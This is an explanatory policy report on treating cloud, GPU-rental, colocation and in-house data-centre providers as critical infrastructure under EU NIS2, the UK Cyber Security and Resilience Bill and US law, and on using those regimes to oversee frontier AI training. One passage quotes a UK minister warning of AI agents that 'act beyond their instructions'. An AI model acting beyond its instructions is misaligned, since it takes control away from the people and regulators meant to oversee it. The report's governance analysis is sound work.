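# AI compute providers as critical infrastructure: the duties that follow and their use for overseeing frontier training

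## What does it mean to designate a compute provider as critical infrastructure?

Governments designate systems and services as critical infrastructure when their loss would seriously harm a country's security, economy or public safety. Examples include electricity, water and hospitals. In recent years several governments have added compute providers, the companies that supply computing power or the buildings that house it. DFRLab's *Critical Infrastructure and the Cloud* (2023), a report from the Atlantic Council think tank, gives the usual reason, which is that the most critical systems now depend on cloud computing and policy has lagged behind. Fires in South Korean data centres and the drone strikes on data centres in 2026 have added to the concern.

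Compute providers also host much of the training of the most capable AI models. A government that already has legal powers over them might use those powers to observe, secure or stop that training. Whether it could do so depends on what is involved in designation, the legal act that places a provider or facility under a critical-infrastructure regime. Designation brings binding duties in some countries and mainly government help in others.

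### The law protects a function

A critical-infrastructure law covers companies and buildings only because a function that society needs depends on them. The European Union's 2022 Critical Entities Resilience Directive, for example, defines an essential service as one that is crucial for vital societal functions, economic activities, public health and safety, or the environment. Critical infrastructure is then any facility, equipment, network or system necessary to provide such a service. A member state identifies an organisation as a "critical entity" if it provides an essential service, it operates and has its infrastructure in that state, and an incident would significantly disrupt essential services.

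The directive also lists what makes a disruption significant: how many users rely on the service, how far other sectors depend on it, how severe and long the effects would be, the provider's market share, the area affected, and whether anyone else could supply the same service. Because of this potential harm, most critical entities must assess their risks, take measures to withstand and recover from incidents, and report incidents. These duties begin ten months after a member state notifies the entities of their status. Member states also identify critical entities in digital infrastructure, but the duties in that sector come from a separate cybersecurity law, the NIS2 directive.

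All of these criteria measure the harm from losing a service, and none concerns what a customer does with it. If a data centre that spends four months training one AI model for one developer burned down, the developer would lose a lot of money, but no hospital would close and no payment would fail. Such a site therefore ranks low by the directive's criteria, however dangerous the model might turn out to be.

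### Three ways to designate

Legislators can define in statute which companies are covered, by type of service and size. The European Union's NIS2 directive mainly works this way. It covers organisations of listed types, including cloud and data-centre services, that are at least medium-sized by the EU's standard definition. A company that meets these criteria is covered without an official having to select it, and must give the authorities its name, contact details and sector.

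In Singapore, the Commissioner of Cybersecurity may designate a particular computer system by written notice to its owner under section 7 of the Cybersecurity Act (reproduced in LawPlayer's *Designation of provider-owned critical information infrastructure*). The Commissioner must first be satisfied that an essential service needs the system for its continuous delivery, that losing the system would have a "debilitating effect" on the availability of that service in Singapore, and that at least part of the system is in the country.

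A government can also designate a whole sector as a matter of policy. On 12 September 2024 the British government classed data centres as Critical National Infrastructure, the first new sector since space and defence in 2015. According to the UK government's *Data centres to be given massive boost and protections from cyber criminals*, the designation covers the buildings and the cloud operators that use them, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The designation gave the industry a dedicated team of officials to watch for threats, priority access to the security agencies, and help in coordinating the emergency services. The announcement placed no new duty on the companies, which the government planned to do through separate legislation, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

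The United States has a similar arrangement. Cloud companies there generally count as critical infrastructure within the information-technology sector, but the responsible agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, relies on voluntary cooperation (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, *Cloud Reassurance*, 2024).

The choice of technique matters for overseeing AI training. A statutory class covers every large provider, whether or not it hosts training, so the regulator gets a long list that doesn't show which providers do. A notice can single out one cluster of machines, but the regulator has to know the cluster exists and determine that an essential service depends on it. A policy label can cover an entire industry in a day, but it creates no new duties for companies unless legislation backs it.

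### Training runs and how to measure them

Training is the stage at which an AI model learns from a large body of data. The computers make a prediction, measure the error, slightly adjust the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and repeat this an enormous number of times. A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable models of its time. The usual legal measure of its size is the total number of FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. To estimate the total, one multiplies the number of chips by the speed of each chip, by the share of that speed actually in use, and by the time. Suppose that 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, work at 40 percent of that speed for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

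10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This figure gives the amount of computing but not its purpose. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that a customer can use the same amount of computing for one large training run, several small ones, or running finished models for users. A provider that knows only what chips a customer used and for how long can therefore calculate the largest training run that could have taken place, but needs other evidence to tell whether it did.

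### Who supplies the computing, and what they can see

A cloud company rents out computing over a network on demand and charges by usage. The largest, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Their most important product for AI training is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which is raw processing, storage and networking on which customers run their own software. The cloud company controls the premises, the hardware, the network and the software that assigns machines to customers, so it can cut off a customer's access. According to Heim and colleagues, it also has information on the hardware a customer orders, the hours of use, the power the machines draw and the traffic between them. It does not ordinarily see the customer's code or data. How much more it knows varies by customer. Pendleton and colleagues found that some large customers design their systems with the provider,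 while for self-service customers the provider may have little beyond billing data and network traffic patterns.

GPU rental companies, or "neo-clouds", specialise in AI work and rent out graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that developers commonly use for training. Brackett (2025), in *Cloudbusting*, names CoreWeave, Lambda, Crusoe and Nebius. They are in much the same position as cloud companies, but it may be less clear who their real customer is. Microsoft accounted for 62 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, and Google arranged to use CoreWeave's machines to supply OpenAI. The company that runs the chips may therefore have a contract only with another cloud company, and not with the AI developer using them. How much a provider can see also depends on the kind of rental. Some providers offer "bare metal", meaning whole servers on which the customer is responsible for all the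 software. The provider still controls its network but, according to Heim and colleagues, has difficulty measuring how hard the chips are working.

A colocation operator, such as Equinix, rents out space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own machines. It controls physical access and the electricity supply. It knows its tenants and can measure the power they draw, but because it doesn't own the servers, it lacks the records of chips and hours that a cloud company uses for billing. Power use alone supports only rough limits on the type and size of the work. A tenant may also be a cloud company whose own customers have no dealings with the colocation operator.

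Finally, some AI developers run in-house data centres, which serve only their owner. The owner can see everything that happens there, but no second company can check it. Heim and colleagues warn that a developer and a provider that are effectively the same entity may have an incentive to collude, and they suggest direct inspections or whistleblower schemes instead. They would still apply their proposals to such companies, so that no developer could escape them by describing its computing as internal. Egan and Heim, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), also leave room for covering in-house computing above a set threshold. Critical-infrastructure law, however, can exclude in-house data centres. The preamble to the European Union's NIS2 directive excludes from the term "data centre service" any corporate data centre that a company owns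 and operates for its own purposes. That makes sense for a law about services to others, but it leaves a gap in the oversight of AI training.

### Two reasons to regulate a compute provider

A government may regulate compute providers to keep their services running. Three American hyperscalers held about two-thirds of the world market for infrastructure and platform services in 2023, according to Pendleton and colleagues. A fault at one of them could affect banks, hospitals and public agencies at the same time. Brackett cites the failure of one of Amazon's cloud regions in October 2025 as a rare event with significant effects.

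A government may also want to use the provider to check what its customers do. Heim and colleagues argue for this by analogy with banks, which must identify their customers, keep records and act against illicit flows of money, and airlines, which must check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse them boarding. Compute providers look well suited to a similar task because few of them can support frontier training, each typically serves several AI developers, and the few customers who deserve attention can be identified by the size of their orders. The provider would secure AI models, keep records, verify what customers are doing and, in some cases, cut off those who break the rules. The proposal is a conceptual model, and Heim and colleagues do not present it as ready for legislation.

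Some measures, such as guards, access controls and up-to-date firmware, serve both resilience and oversight because they protect the service and any model weights stored on it. In other respects the two purposes conflict. Resilience law is meant to protect customers from interruptions, whereas oversight involves monitoring customers and may require interrupting their service. Security measures that by default keep cloud staff out of customers' data improve resilience but make verification harder. If a developer trains a dangerous model without an outage or intrusion, a resilience regulator has no incident to investigate.

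Most of the laws now in force are meant to keep services running. The question for each is how far it can also serve as a checkpoint on AI developers, as it stands or with amendments.

### Which part of the cloud is critical?

Even when designation is used for its original purpose, its scope is hard to set. The Carnegie Endowment's policy analysis *Cloud as Critical Infrastructure* gives the example of the Chicago Department of Transportation. If the department relies on Google Maps to coordinate its work, and Google Maps runs on Google Cloud, it is unclear whether just Google Maps or all of Google Cloud is vital. A broad designation includes services that nobody urgently needs, and its boundaries blur as cloud companies integrate with telecommunications companies. A narrow designation, focused on a single provider or critical customer, can miss how much these organisations depend on one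 another, especially where customers spread their work over several clouds.

Carnegie describes three approaches, from mildest to most severe. A government can treat cloud computing as part of the supply chain of existing critical infrastructure. It can designate particular services, such as software for healthcare delivery or disaster relief. Or it can designate the cloud itself, meaning all the cloud services now available. Under the mildest approach, what is critical is the service that depends on the cloud, so the duties can fall on the cloud's user. Singapore has added a version of this approach to its Cybersecurity Act. Rahmat Lim's *Amendments to Cybersecurity Act 2018* explains that a new part of the Act covers organisations that provide essential services using a third party's computer system, in Singapore or abroad. These organisations become responsible for the system's cybersecurity.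 One argument for placing duties on users is that cloud companies often do not know how critical their customers' data is.

In *Why a Critical Infrastructure Designation for Cloud Won't Enhance Security*, Yinuo Geng, a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, opposes designation. Geng argues that "the cloud" covers too many kinds of company for a single set of rules, that competition already pushes providers to recover quickly from outages, and that many data losses happen because customers misconfigure their storage. Geng would have governments help existing sectors use the cloud well and clarify who is responsible for what. *A New Lifeline to Prioritize in Infrastructure Protection* (2023), a column in the trade publication HSToday, instead proposes making cloud computing a "lifeline function", a category for the basic services on which other infrastructure relies.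 It cites a projection that cloud services would make up over two-thirds of all computing and storage infrastructure by the end of 2026.

Geng's argument is more convincing about customers' mistakes than about concentration. Pendleton and colleagues note that a single provider handles many functions, such as managing login credentials. A hospital can configure its storage perfectly and still lose access if the provider's credential management fails. This supports placing some duties on the provider, but it does not settle how many of the provider's services those duties should cover.

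Carnegie Endowment also warns that designation may make companies less careful if they expect the government to rescue them. It adds that as more countries designate the cloud, customers may suspect that governments have privileged access to it, which could hold back the international market. Customers would have more reason to suspect this if a government did use designation to observe AI developers, and developers who can choose where to work might move to another country.

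Whether designation covers AI training depends largely on the scope a government chooses. A cluster that runs a finished model for hospitals could qualify under any of Carnegie's three approaches, because an essential service depends on it. A cluster that only trains models would probably be covered only if the government designates the cloud as a whole. Even then, a developer that trains in its own data centre might not be covered, because it doesn't supply computing to anyone else.

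## What do the EU's NIS2 directive and the UK's new cyber law require of cloud and data-centre companies?

The European Union's NIS2 directive and the United Kingdom's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill impose similar duties on compute providers. Providers must secure their systems, send a first report of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72. Neither text requires a provider to find out who owns its customers or what they compute. The biggest difference is that NIS2 leaves out in-house data centres, while the UK bill would cover those of 10 megawatts or more. NIS2 is in force, though many countries were late in turning it into national law. The UK bill was still before Parliament at the start of December 2026.

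### Which companies NIS2 covers

NIS2 (Directive 2022/2555) lists cloud computing and data-centre services under digital infrastructure in its first annex. The directive requires a company to be at least medium-sized, which means having 50 or more employees, or a yearly turnover and a balance sheet that both exceed €10 million. Data centres need few staff, so the financial thresholds matter for them. A GPU rental company with 30 employees can count as medium-sized, and it counts as large once its turnover exceeds €50 million and its balance sheet exceeds €43 million. A company that rents out a cluster big enough for frontier training would easily exceed both figures.

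Large companies in the first annex are "essential entities", and medium-sized ones are usually "important entities". Both have the same security and reporting duties, but authorities supervise essential entities more closely and can impose larger fines on them.

Few commercial providers fall outside the definitions. A cloud computing service gives customers on-demand control of, and remote access to, a "scalable and elastic pool" of shareable computing resources. This covers IaaS and most GPU rental. A data-centre service provides structures for housing, connecting and running IT equipment, together with power and cooling, which includes colocation. A company might argue that a cluster leased to a single customer for several years is neither elastic nor shareable, but it would then probably be providing a data-centre service.

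Cloud and data-centre companies answer to the authorities of one EU member state, the one where they mainly take their decisions about cybersecurity. This is called their main establishment. If a company takes those decisions outside the EU, as an American company may, its main establishment is where it carries out its cybersecurity operations in the EU or, failing that, where it has the most employees in the EU. A company with no establishment in the EU must appoint a representative in a member state where it offers its services. The Irish authority therefore supervises a cluster in Germany if the owner's main establishment is in Ireland. German officials may supervise the cluster if the Irish authority asks for their help, within the limits of that request.

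These companies must report their names, contact details, the countries they serve and their internet address ranges for a register kept by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The register does not record their chips, electrical capacity or customers.

### Security measures and management liability

Article 21 requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage the risks to the systems that a company uses for its operations or its services. It names ten areas:

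- risk analysis and security policies
- incident handling
- backup, disaster recovery and crisis management
- supply-chain security
- security in buying, developing and maintaining systems
- checks on whether the measures work
- basic cyber hygiene and training
- encryption
- staff security, access control and asset management
- multi-factor authentication and secure communications

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) turns these headings into detailed requirements for cloud and data-centre companies, drawing on international standards such as ISO/IEC 27001. The measures must address "all hazards", including theft, fire, flood, power failure and unauthorised physical access. Companies therefore need physical protections, such as fire compartments and flood sensors, as well as firewalls. The requirements vary with a company's size and exposure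 to risk. A company may decline to follow a requirement that applies only "where appropriate" or "to the extent feasible" if it documents its reasons.

Companies must keep an inventory of their assets, which could help a government find large AI clusters. The European Commission suggests that a comprehensive inventory would record each asset's identifier, owner, type and location. The inventory is meant to help protect the equipment, but the authorities may demand any documents they need for supervision, so in principle they could use it to learn how many AI chips a provider has and in which building. They would not learn what the chips were doing, and a company could challenge a request unrelated to its cybersecurity.

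Article 20 requires a company's management body to approve the security measures, oversee them and take training. Member states must make it possible to hold individual members of that body liable if the company breaches Article 21.

### Reporting an incident

NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data, or of the services that a computer system offers. Article 23 requires companies to report significant incidents, which are those that have caused or could cause severe disruption or financial loss to the company, or considerable damage to other people.

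The company must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, stating whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident might affect other countries. Within 72 hours it must send a notification with a first assessment of severity and impact, and any technical traces of an attack. Within a month of that notification, it must send a final report describing the incident, its probable cause, the response and any cross-border effects. If the incident is still going on at that point, the company sends a progress report instead, then the final report within a month of dealing with the incident. Where appropriate, it must also tell customers whose service is likely to suffer.

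The directive's definition of "significant" is vague, so the implementing regulation adds numbers for cloud and data-centre companies:

| Event | Cloud company | Data-centre company |
|---|---|---|
| Service completely unavailable | For more than 30 minutes | For any length of time |
| Service limited | For more than one hour, affecting over 5 percent of the service's EU users or over 1 million of them, whichever is fewer | For more than one hour |
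| Data compromised, malicious act suspected | Always significant | Always significant |
| Data compromised by other causes | If it affects over 5 percent of the service's EU users or over 1 million, whichever is fewer | No separate criterion |
| Physical access to the site compromised | No separate criterion | Always significant |

Some criteria apply to both cloud and data-centre companies. An incident is significant if it has caused or could cause a direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5 percent of the company's yearly turnover, whichever is lower. The threshold is therefore €500,000 for any company with a turnover above €10 million. Incidents involving death, considerable harm to someone's health or the leak of the company's own trade secrets also qualify, as does a suspected malicious intrusion that could severely disrupt operations. Two or more smaller incidents within six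 months count as one significant incident if they seem to have the same root cause and together reach the financial threshold. Scheduled maintenance does not count as a significant incident.

Suppose a cloud company's virtual-machine service has 400,000 users in the EU. At 14:00 on a Monday the cooling fails in one data centre, and 30,000 of those users lose their machines until 15:20. The service as a whole keeps running, so the 30-minute criterion does not apply. The outage becomes significant once it has affected more than 20,000 users (5% of 400,000, which is less than 1 million) for more than an hour, which happens just after 15:00. If the company realises this at 16:00, its early warning is due by 16:00 on Tuesday and its notification by 16:00 on Thursday. If a colocation operator owns the building, it must also report, because it failed to provide its full service for over an hour.

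Now suppose the same failure stops only a cluster of 100,000 chips, on which a single AI developer is training a model. Users, under the regulation, include customers under contract and people who work on the system through a business customer. If 300 of the developer's staff use the cluster, the outage affects fewer than 0.1 percent of users and never meets the 5 percent test. The outage could still be reportable under the financial criterion, since direct losses include the provider's lost revenue. At an assumed price of €2 per chip per hour, the provider would lose €200,000 an hour, and its losses would reach €500,000 after two and a half hours. An authority might also treat the cluster as a separate service, in which case 30 minutes would be enough to make the outage reportable.

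The regulator would probably learn of a long outage affecting a frontier training run, and the final report might contain a good deal of information about the cluster.

### Supervision and fines

The authorities can inspect an essential entity without waiting for a problem. Their powers include on-site inspections, random checks, security audits, technical scans and demands for data and documents. They normally act against an important entity only once they have evidence that it may be breaking the rules. They can give both types of entity binding instructions and order them to stop an infringement. If an essential entity does not comply, they can suspend a certification or authorisation for its services, or ask for its chief executive to be temporarily banned from managerial duties. The suspension power is of limited use against compute providers because renting out computing does not generally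 require an authorisation.

Member states must set the maximum fine for an essential entity to at least €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For important entities, the figures are €7 million and 1.4 percent.

All of these powers enforce the directive's own duties, so a cloud company that secures its systems and reports its incidents complies with NIS2, whatever its customers are training.

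### The Critical Entities Resilience Directive adds little

Under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, member states had until 17 July 2026 to identify their critical entities, including those in digital infrastructure. Article 8 exempts the digital infrastructure entities from the directive's rules on risk assessments by companies, resilience measures, background checks, incident reports and enforcement, because the legislators considered the duties in NIS2 at least equivalent. Member states may still add stricter national rules.

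The one consequence of identification under NIS2 is that a critical entity automatically becomes an essential entity, whatever its size. A member state could use this to supervise a small but important data-centre company more closely, but only if an essential service depended on it, which again excludes a cluster that only trains models.

### NIS2 contains no duty to identify cloud customers

NIS2 does include a customer-identification rule, but it applies to the domain-name industry rather than to cloud and data-centre companies. To make the domain-name system more secure, Article 28 requires domain-name registries, and the companies that sell domain names, to keep an accurate database of each registrant's name, email address and telephone number. They must have and publish procedures for verifying these details, and answer justified requests for access within 72 hours.

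NIS2 requires registrars to verify a customer's name before selling them a web address, but no article imposes the same duty on cloud companies. Under NIS2, a customer could therefore rent 10,000 GPUs without any check. The EU AI Act sets a training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the duties attached to it fall on the model's developer.

The duty to secure the supply chain covers the companies a provider buys from, so it does not fill this gap. The European Commission also expects background checks on employees and, where applicable, on direct suppliers, but not on customers.

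The access-control rules come closest to a duty to know the customer. The implementing regulation counts anyone with access to a company's systems as a "user", and its annex requires the company to give users unique identities and link each identity to a single person. A strict authority could apply this to customers' accounts. The provider would then know which account had done what, but it would still have no duty to check a passport, trace the owners of a shell company or ask what a cluster was for. The EU would have to amend the directive to impose those duties, and it could use Article 28 as a model.

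### In-house data centres under EU law

Recital 35 of NIS2 excludes in-house data centres. Recitals explain a directive and do not create rules, but this one is consistent with the operative text, which defines a *service*. An AI company that trains models in its own data centre and sells no listed service is therefore outside NIS2.

The gap is narrower for companies that the directive covers for another reason. Article 21 applies to the systems that a company uses "for their operations or for the provision of their services". Google and Microsoft sell cloud services, so their security duties plausibly extend to clusters that they keep for their own AI research. A developer that sells access to its models over the internet may also be providing a cloud service, because cloud services under NIS2 include software that customers use remotely. Its training cluster would then arguably be part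 of its operations. Much depends on corporate structure, because the duties fall on a legal entity. The recital does not settle whether a subsidiary that runs a data centre solely for its parent company is in-house.

Even where the security duties apply to an in-house research cluster, its operator would have to report few incidents. The numerical criteria for cloud companies depend on harm to the users of a cloud service, and an in-house research cluster has no such users. The general criteria, such as a loss above €500,000, would still apply.

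The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive does cover these sites. It requires owners and operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power, including in-house corporate ones, to report data such as floor area, energy use and water use every year. A government looking for large private clusters in the EU would therefore learn more from energy statistics than from the cybersecurity register. The statistics would show how much power a site uses, but not what it uses the power for.

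### Late transposition and pending changes in the EU

Member states had to write NIS2 into national law by 17 October 2024. On 7 May 2025 the Commission sent formal warnings to 19 of the 27 for failing to report that they had fully done so. The 19 included Ireland, where Microsoft and Google have their European headquarters, Luxembourg, where Amazon has its own, and Germany, whose law took effect on 6 December 2025. The implementing regulation applies directly in every member state, but inspections and fines depend on national law. For a time, therefore, several of the largest providers had detailed duties but no authority fully equipped to enforce them.

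In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single online entry point for incident reports as part of its digital omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU technology law. A cloud company hit by an attack may currently have to report it separately under NIS2, data-protection law and the rules for financial services. Under the proposal, it would file through a system run by ENISA, which would pass the information to each authority.

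In January 2026 the Commission proposed amendments to NIS2 and a new version of the Cybersecurity Act, the law that governs ENISA and EU security certificates. Companies somewhat above medium size, with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets, would generally become important entities instead of essential ones. ENISA would do more to coordinate supervision of companies that work across borders. The new Cybersecurity Act would let the EU restrict critical sectors' use of equipment from suppliers it considers high-risk. Neither the omnibus nor the January proposals would require cloud companies to identify their customers or report large training runs.

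When the Commission announced the Cloud and AI Development Act in April 2025, the Act's main aim was to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, partly through faster permits. The Commission also wanted secure European cloud services for especially critical uses. The Act could attach conditions to the faster permits, such as requiring developers to disclose who will use a site, but the announcement did not propose any.

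### The UK rules now in force

The British government gave data centres critical national infrastructure status in September 2024, which brought them official help but no binding duties. Cloud companies have had duties since 2018 under the Network and Information Systems Regulations, which implemented NIS2's predecessor. The Regulations require medium-sized and large cloud companies to register with the Information Commissioner, take proportionate security measures and report incidents with a substantial impact within 72 hours. The Regulations do not cover data centres as such. According to the UK government's *Data centres*, a policy paper last updated in March 2026, data centres have no minimum requirements for cybersecurity or resilience.

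The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced on 12 November 2025, would change this by amending the 2018 Regulations. It passed the Commons on 16 June 2026 and went through committee in the Lords in September, according to the list of stages in the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the Lords were due to take the bill up again on 7 December. At the start of December, the bill had therefore not received Royal Assent, which would make it an Act.

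Even after Royal Assent, ministers must make secondary legislation (detailed rules issued under powers in an Act) before the data-centre duties come into force. The government's plans include a phased start and a consultation on technical thresholds, according to MLex's *UK implementation plans for cyber bill include phased new duties* (2026).

### What the UK bill would require of data centres

The UK thresholds are based on electrical power, rather than on staff numbers and financial size as in NIS2. A data centre that serves outside customers would be covered if its critical IT load ("rated IT load" in the bill) is at least 1 megawatt. The threshold is 10 megawatts for a data centre operated solely for its owner's IT needs. The UK government plans to adjust these figures as technology and risks change. It would exempt services that the intelligence agencies provide, and those that handle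 data classified as secret or top secret for the government.

This is a better test than NIS2's for overseeing AI, because power is a rough measure of computing capacity and a company cannot escape the test by having few employees or no customers. The 100,000-chip cluster in the example above would need well over 100 megawatts, so it would exceed either threshold many times over. It would be covered in the UK even if a developer had built it only to train its own models.

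Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise the sector. An operator would have three months from designation to give Ofcom its name, address and contact details. It would also have to manage the risks to its systems and keep its service running. Ofcom could demand information, enter and inspect premises, interview staff, order interim security measures and impose fines. Cloud companies would stay under the Information Commissioner, so a large AI cluster could have one regulator for the building and another for the computing service inside it.

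The reporting rules resemble those of NIS2. Companies would have to send a first notification within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. Both would also go to the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber threats. After the full report, data-centre operators, cloud companies and companies that manage other firms' IT would have to identify the customers the incident had probably harmed and notify them. According to Business Quarter, they would also have to keep those customers informed as the incident developed. An AI developer would thus have a firmer right to hear about a break-in at its provider than under NIS2, which requires notice to customers only "where appropriate".

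The bill would also require data-centre operators to report incidents that "could have had" a significant impact, including near misses, whereas reporting near misses is voluntary under NIS2. The UK government has left the factors that determine significance to secondary legislation. There is not yet a British equivalent of the EU's 30-minute or 5 percent tests, so we cannot tell whether the cooling failure would be reportable in the UK.

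The government justifies these duties by the cost of outages, which it estimates at low single-digit billions of pounds a year for the industry and £0.7 billion in lost productivity for customers in 2019. In July 2022, two data centres serving one NHS hospital trust failed during a heatwave. Most clinical IT systems at three hospitals went down, and the trust spent an unplanned £1.4 million on technology. The market is also concentrated, with ten operators earning 80 percent of the revenue. These arguments concern hospitals and businesses that lose a service. They don't justify covering a site that serves only its owner's research, although the 10-megawatt rule covers such sites too.

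Under the bill, ministers could use secondary legislation to expand the information that operators must give Ofcom. They might require the number of AI chips at each site, or the names of customers who rent more than a certain amount of power, without a new Act. Any such requirement would have to serve the regime's purpose, which is the security and resilience of network and information systems. Ministers could fairly claim that Ofcom needs to know which sites hold valuable AI systems in order to protect them, but a rule requiring operators to report on the content of customers' training runs would be much harder to defend in court.

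### Ministerial directions and the AI amendments

The bill also gives the government a power of direction. In the original version, a minister could give a binding order to a regulated company or its regulator when a threat to the company's systems put national security at risk, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). The order had to be necessary and proportionate. The government's examples were orders to step up monitoring or to isolate a high-risk system. Under the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), fines for disobeying a direction could reach £17 million or 10 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. For serious breaches of the ordinary duties, the maximum was £17 million or 4 percent.

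The government revised this part in the Lords. Amendments in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) describe the directions as applying "in particular circumstances involving a risk to national security interests". *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the government also considered new powers over purchasing, including a ban on buying from risky vendors.

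Some members of Parliament wanted a power aimed directly at AI. *Alex Sobel's amendment* proposed a clause under which regulations could let a minister order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems used in them, in "an AI security or operational emergency". Sobel is a Labour MP, and Computer Weekly reported that the campaign group Control AI backed his proposal. The government rejected it in September 2026. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), the government argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the same system remained available or was built elsewhere. That is a reasonable objection to cutting off access to a finished model, but a weaker one to stopping a training run in Britain, since a shutdown would at least end or delay that run.

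A month later the government itself took more limited steps. In a statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the minister for AI warned of serious incidents in which AI agents "behave unexpectedly or act beyond their instructions" (Narayan, 2026). The minister promised a specialist capability to respond to major incidents of this kind, and a review of how the bill could better protect essential services against emerging threats. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment meant to help it understand how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

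Critics read the amendment much more broadly. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) argues that it would give the government very wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. The two accounts are compatible, because a power limited to investigating incidents can still apply to many companies. If Smith is right, the government could question AI developers directly and would depend less on what a data-centre operator can see. Secondary legislation, which ministers have yet to write, would largely determine how far the power extends.

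## What would critical-infrastructure status change in the United States?

In the United States, critical-infrastructure status mainly determines which federal agency helps an industry protect itself. Cloud and data-centre companies already have this status through two existing sectors, and no general federal law sets security standards for them. A 2022 law will require many of them to report cyberattacks, but the rule implementing it was still under White House review in November 2026. Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026 led to calls for a separate data-centre sector. The resulting proposals would give data centres more federal attention and protection, but none expressly requires a company to tell the government what its customers are training.

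### Sixteen sectors and their agencies

Federal law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on national security, "national economic security", or public health or safety. The EU's test is also the harm a loss would cause, but the American definition also counts harm to economic security, so an official could more easily argue that a large training cluster qualifies.

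Presidents use policy documents to divide this infrastructure into sectors. President Biden signed the current one, National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22), in April 2024, and the Trump administration has been reviewing it. It names 16 sectors, including energy, water, communications and information technology, and assigns each to one or more federal agencies. These "sector risk management agencies" help owners and operators identify and reduce threats, evaluate risks and respond to incidents, according to written testimony to Congress by Montgomery (2026), a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank. The Department of Homeland Security leads or co-leads ten sectors and has delegated the work for nine of them to its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

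These responsibilities fall on the agencies. Belonging to a sector does not oblige a company to register with CISA, meet a security standard or share information. Some sectors have binding security rules, but these come from separate statutes. CISA could inspect high-risk chemical plants and fine those that broke its security standards until Congress let that programme lapse in July 2023. The chemical industry remained one of the 16 sectors after CISA lost these powers.

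American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a think-tank report, describes the sector agencies as having authority to set minimum security requirements. They have that authority only where a statute grants it. A presidential memorandum can direct agencies to use their existing powers, but it cannot create new powers over private companies.

### Where data centres sit now

Data centres and cloud infrastructure fall partly in the information-technology sector and partly in the communications sector. CISA is responsible for both, but outsiders cannot easily find out how it divides the work. According to Montgomery, the most recent public communications plan dates from 2015, and the last finalized national plan from 2013. A task force that linked the two sectors expired in January 2026.

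A data-centre company can receive warnings from CISA and report incidents to it voluntarily, and a federal programme can protect what the company submits from disclosure. Companies are more willing to share information if the law shields them. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies from liability when they shared signs of an attack with the government. It lapsed in September 2025, and Congress then revived it until 30 September 2026. In November, associations of infrastructure operators were asking Congress to renew it for ten years (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*).

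American Security Project points out that no federal rule requires background checks or security clearances for people with access to AI data centres. Providers that host federal systems face stricter rules under FedRAMP, the federal scheme for approving cloud services. They must meet physical security standards, and those hosting the most important systems must have enough spare capacity to recover from a failure. These rules do not cover a commercial cluster on which an AI developer trains a model.

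### What CIRCIA would require

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) is the main move towards binding duties. Congress passed it in 2022, after attacks such as those on SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline raised concerns about relying on voluntary reports, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). A covered company will have to report a serious cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. CIRCIA has no equivalent of NIS2's 24-hour early warning.

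The duties begin only when CISA's detailed rule takes effect. CISA published a proposal in April 2024, missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for a final version, and sent one to the White House on 1 October 2026. It was still pending on 10 November, when only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). The draft final text is not public. The law firm Wiley Rein says in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that businesses might still lobby on several points, including the range of companies covered. Companies have complained about having to report the same incident to several agencies. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said that officials had worked to fit the rule into existing requirements (*White House cyber leader says CIRCIA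 will harmonize incident reporting*, Federal News Network, 2026).

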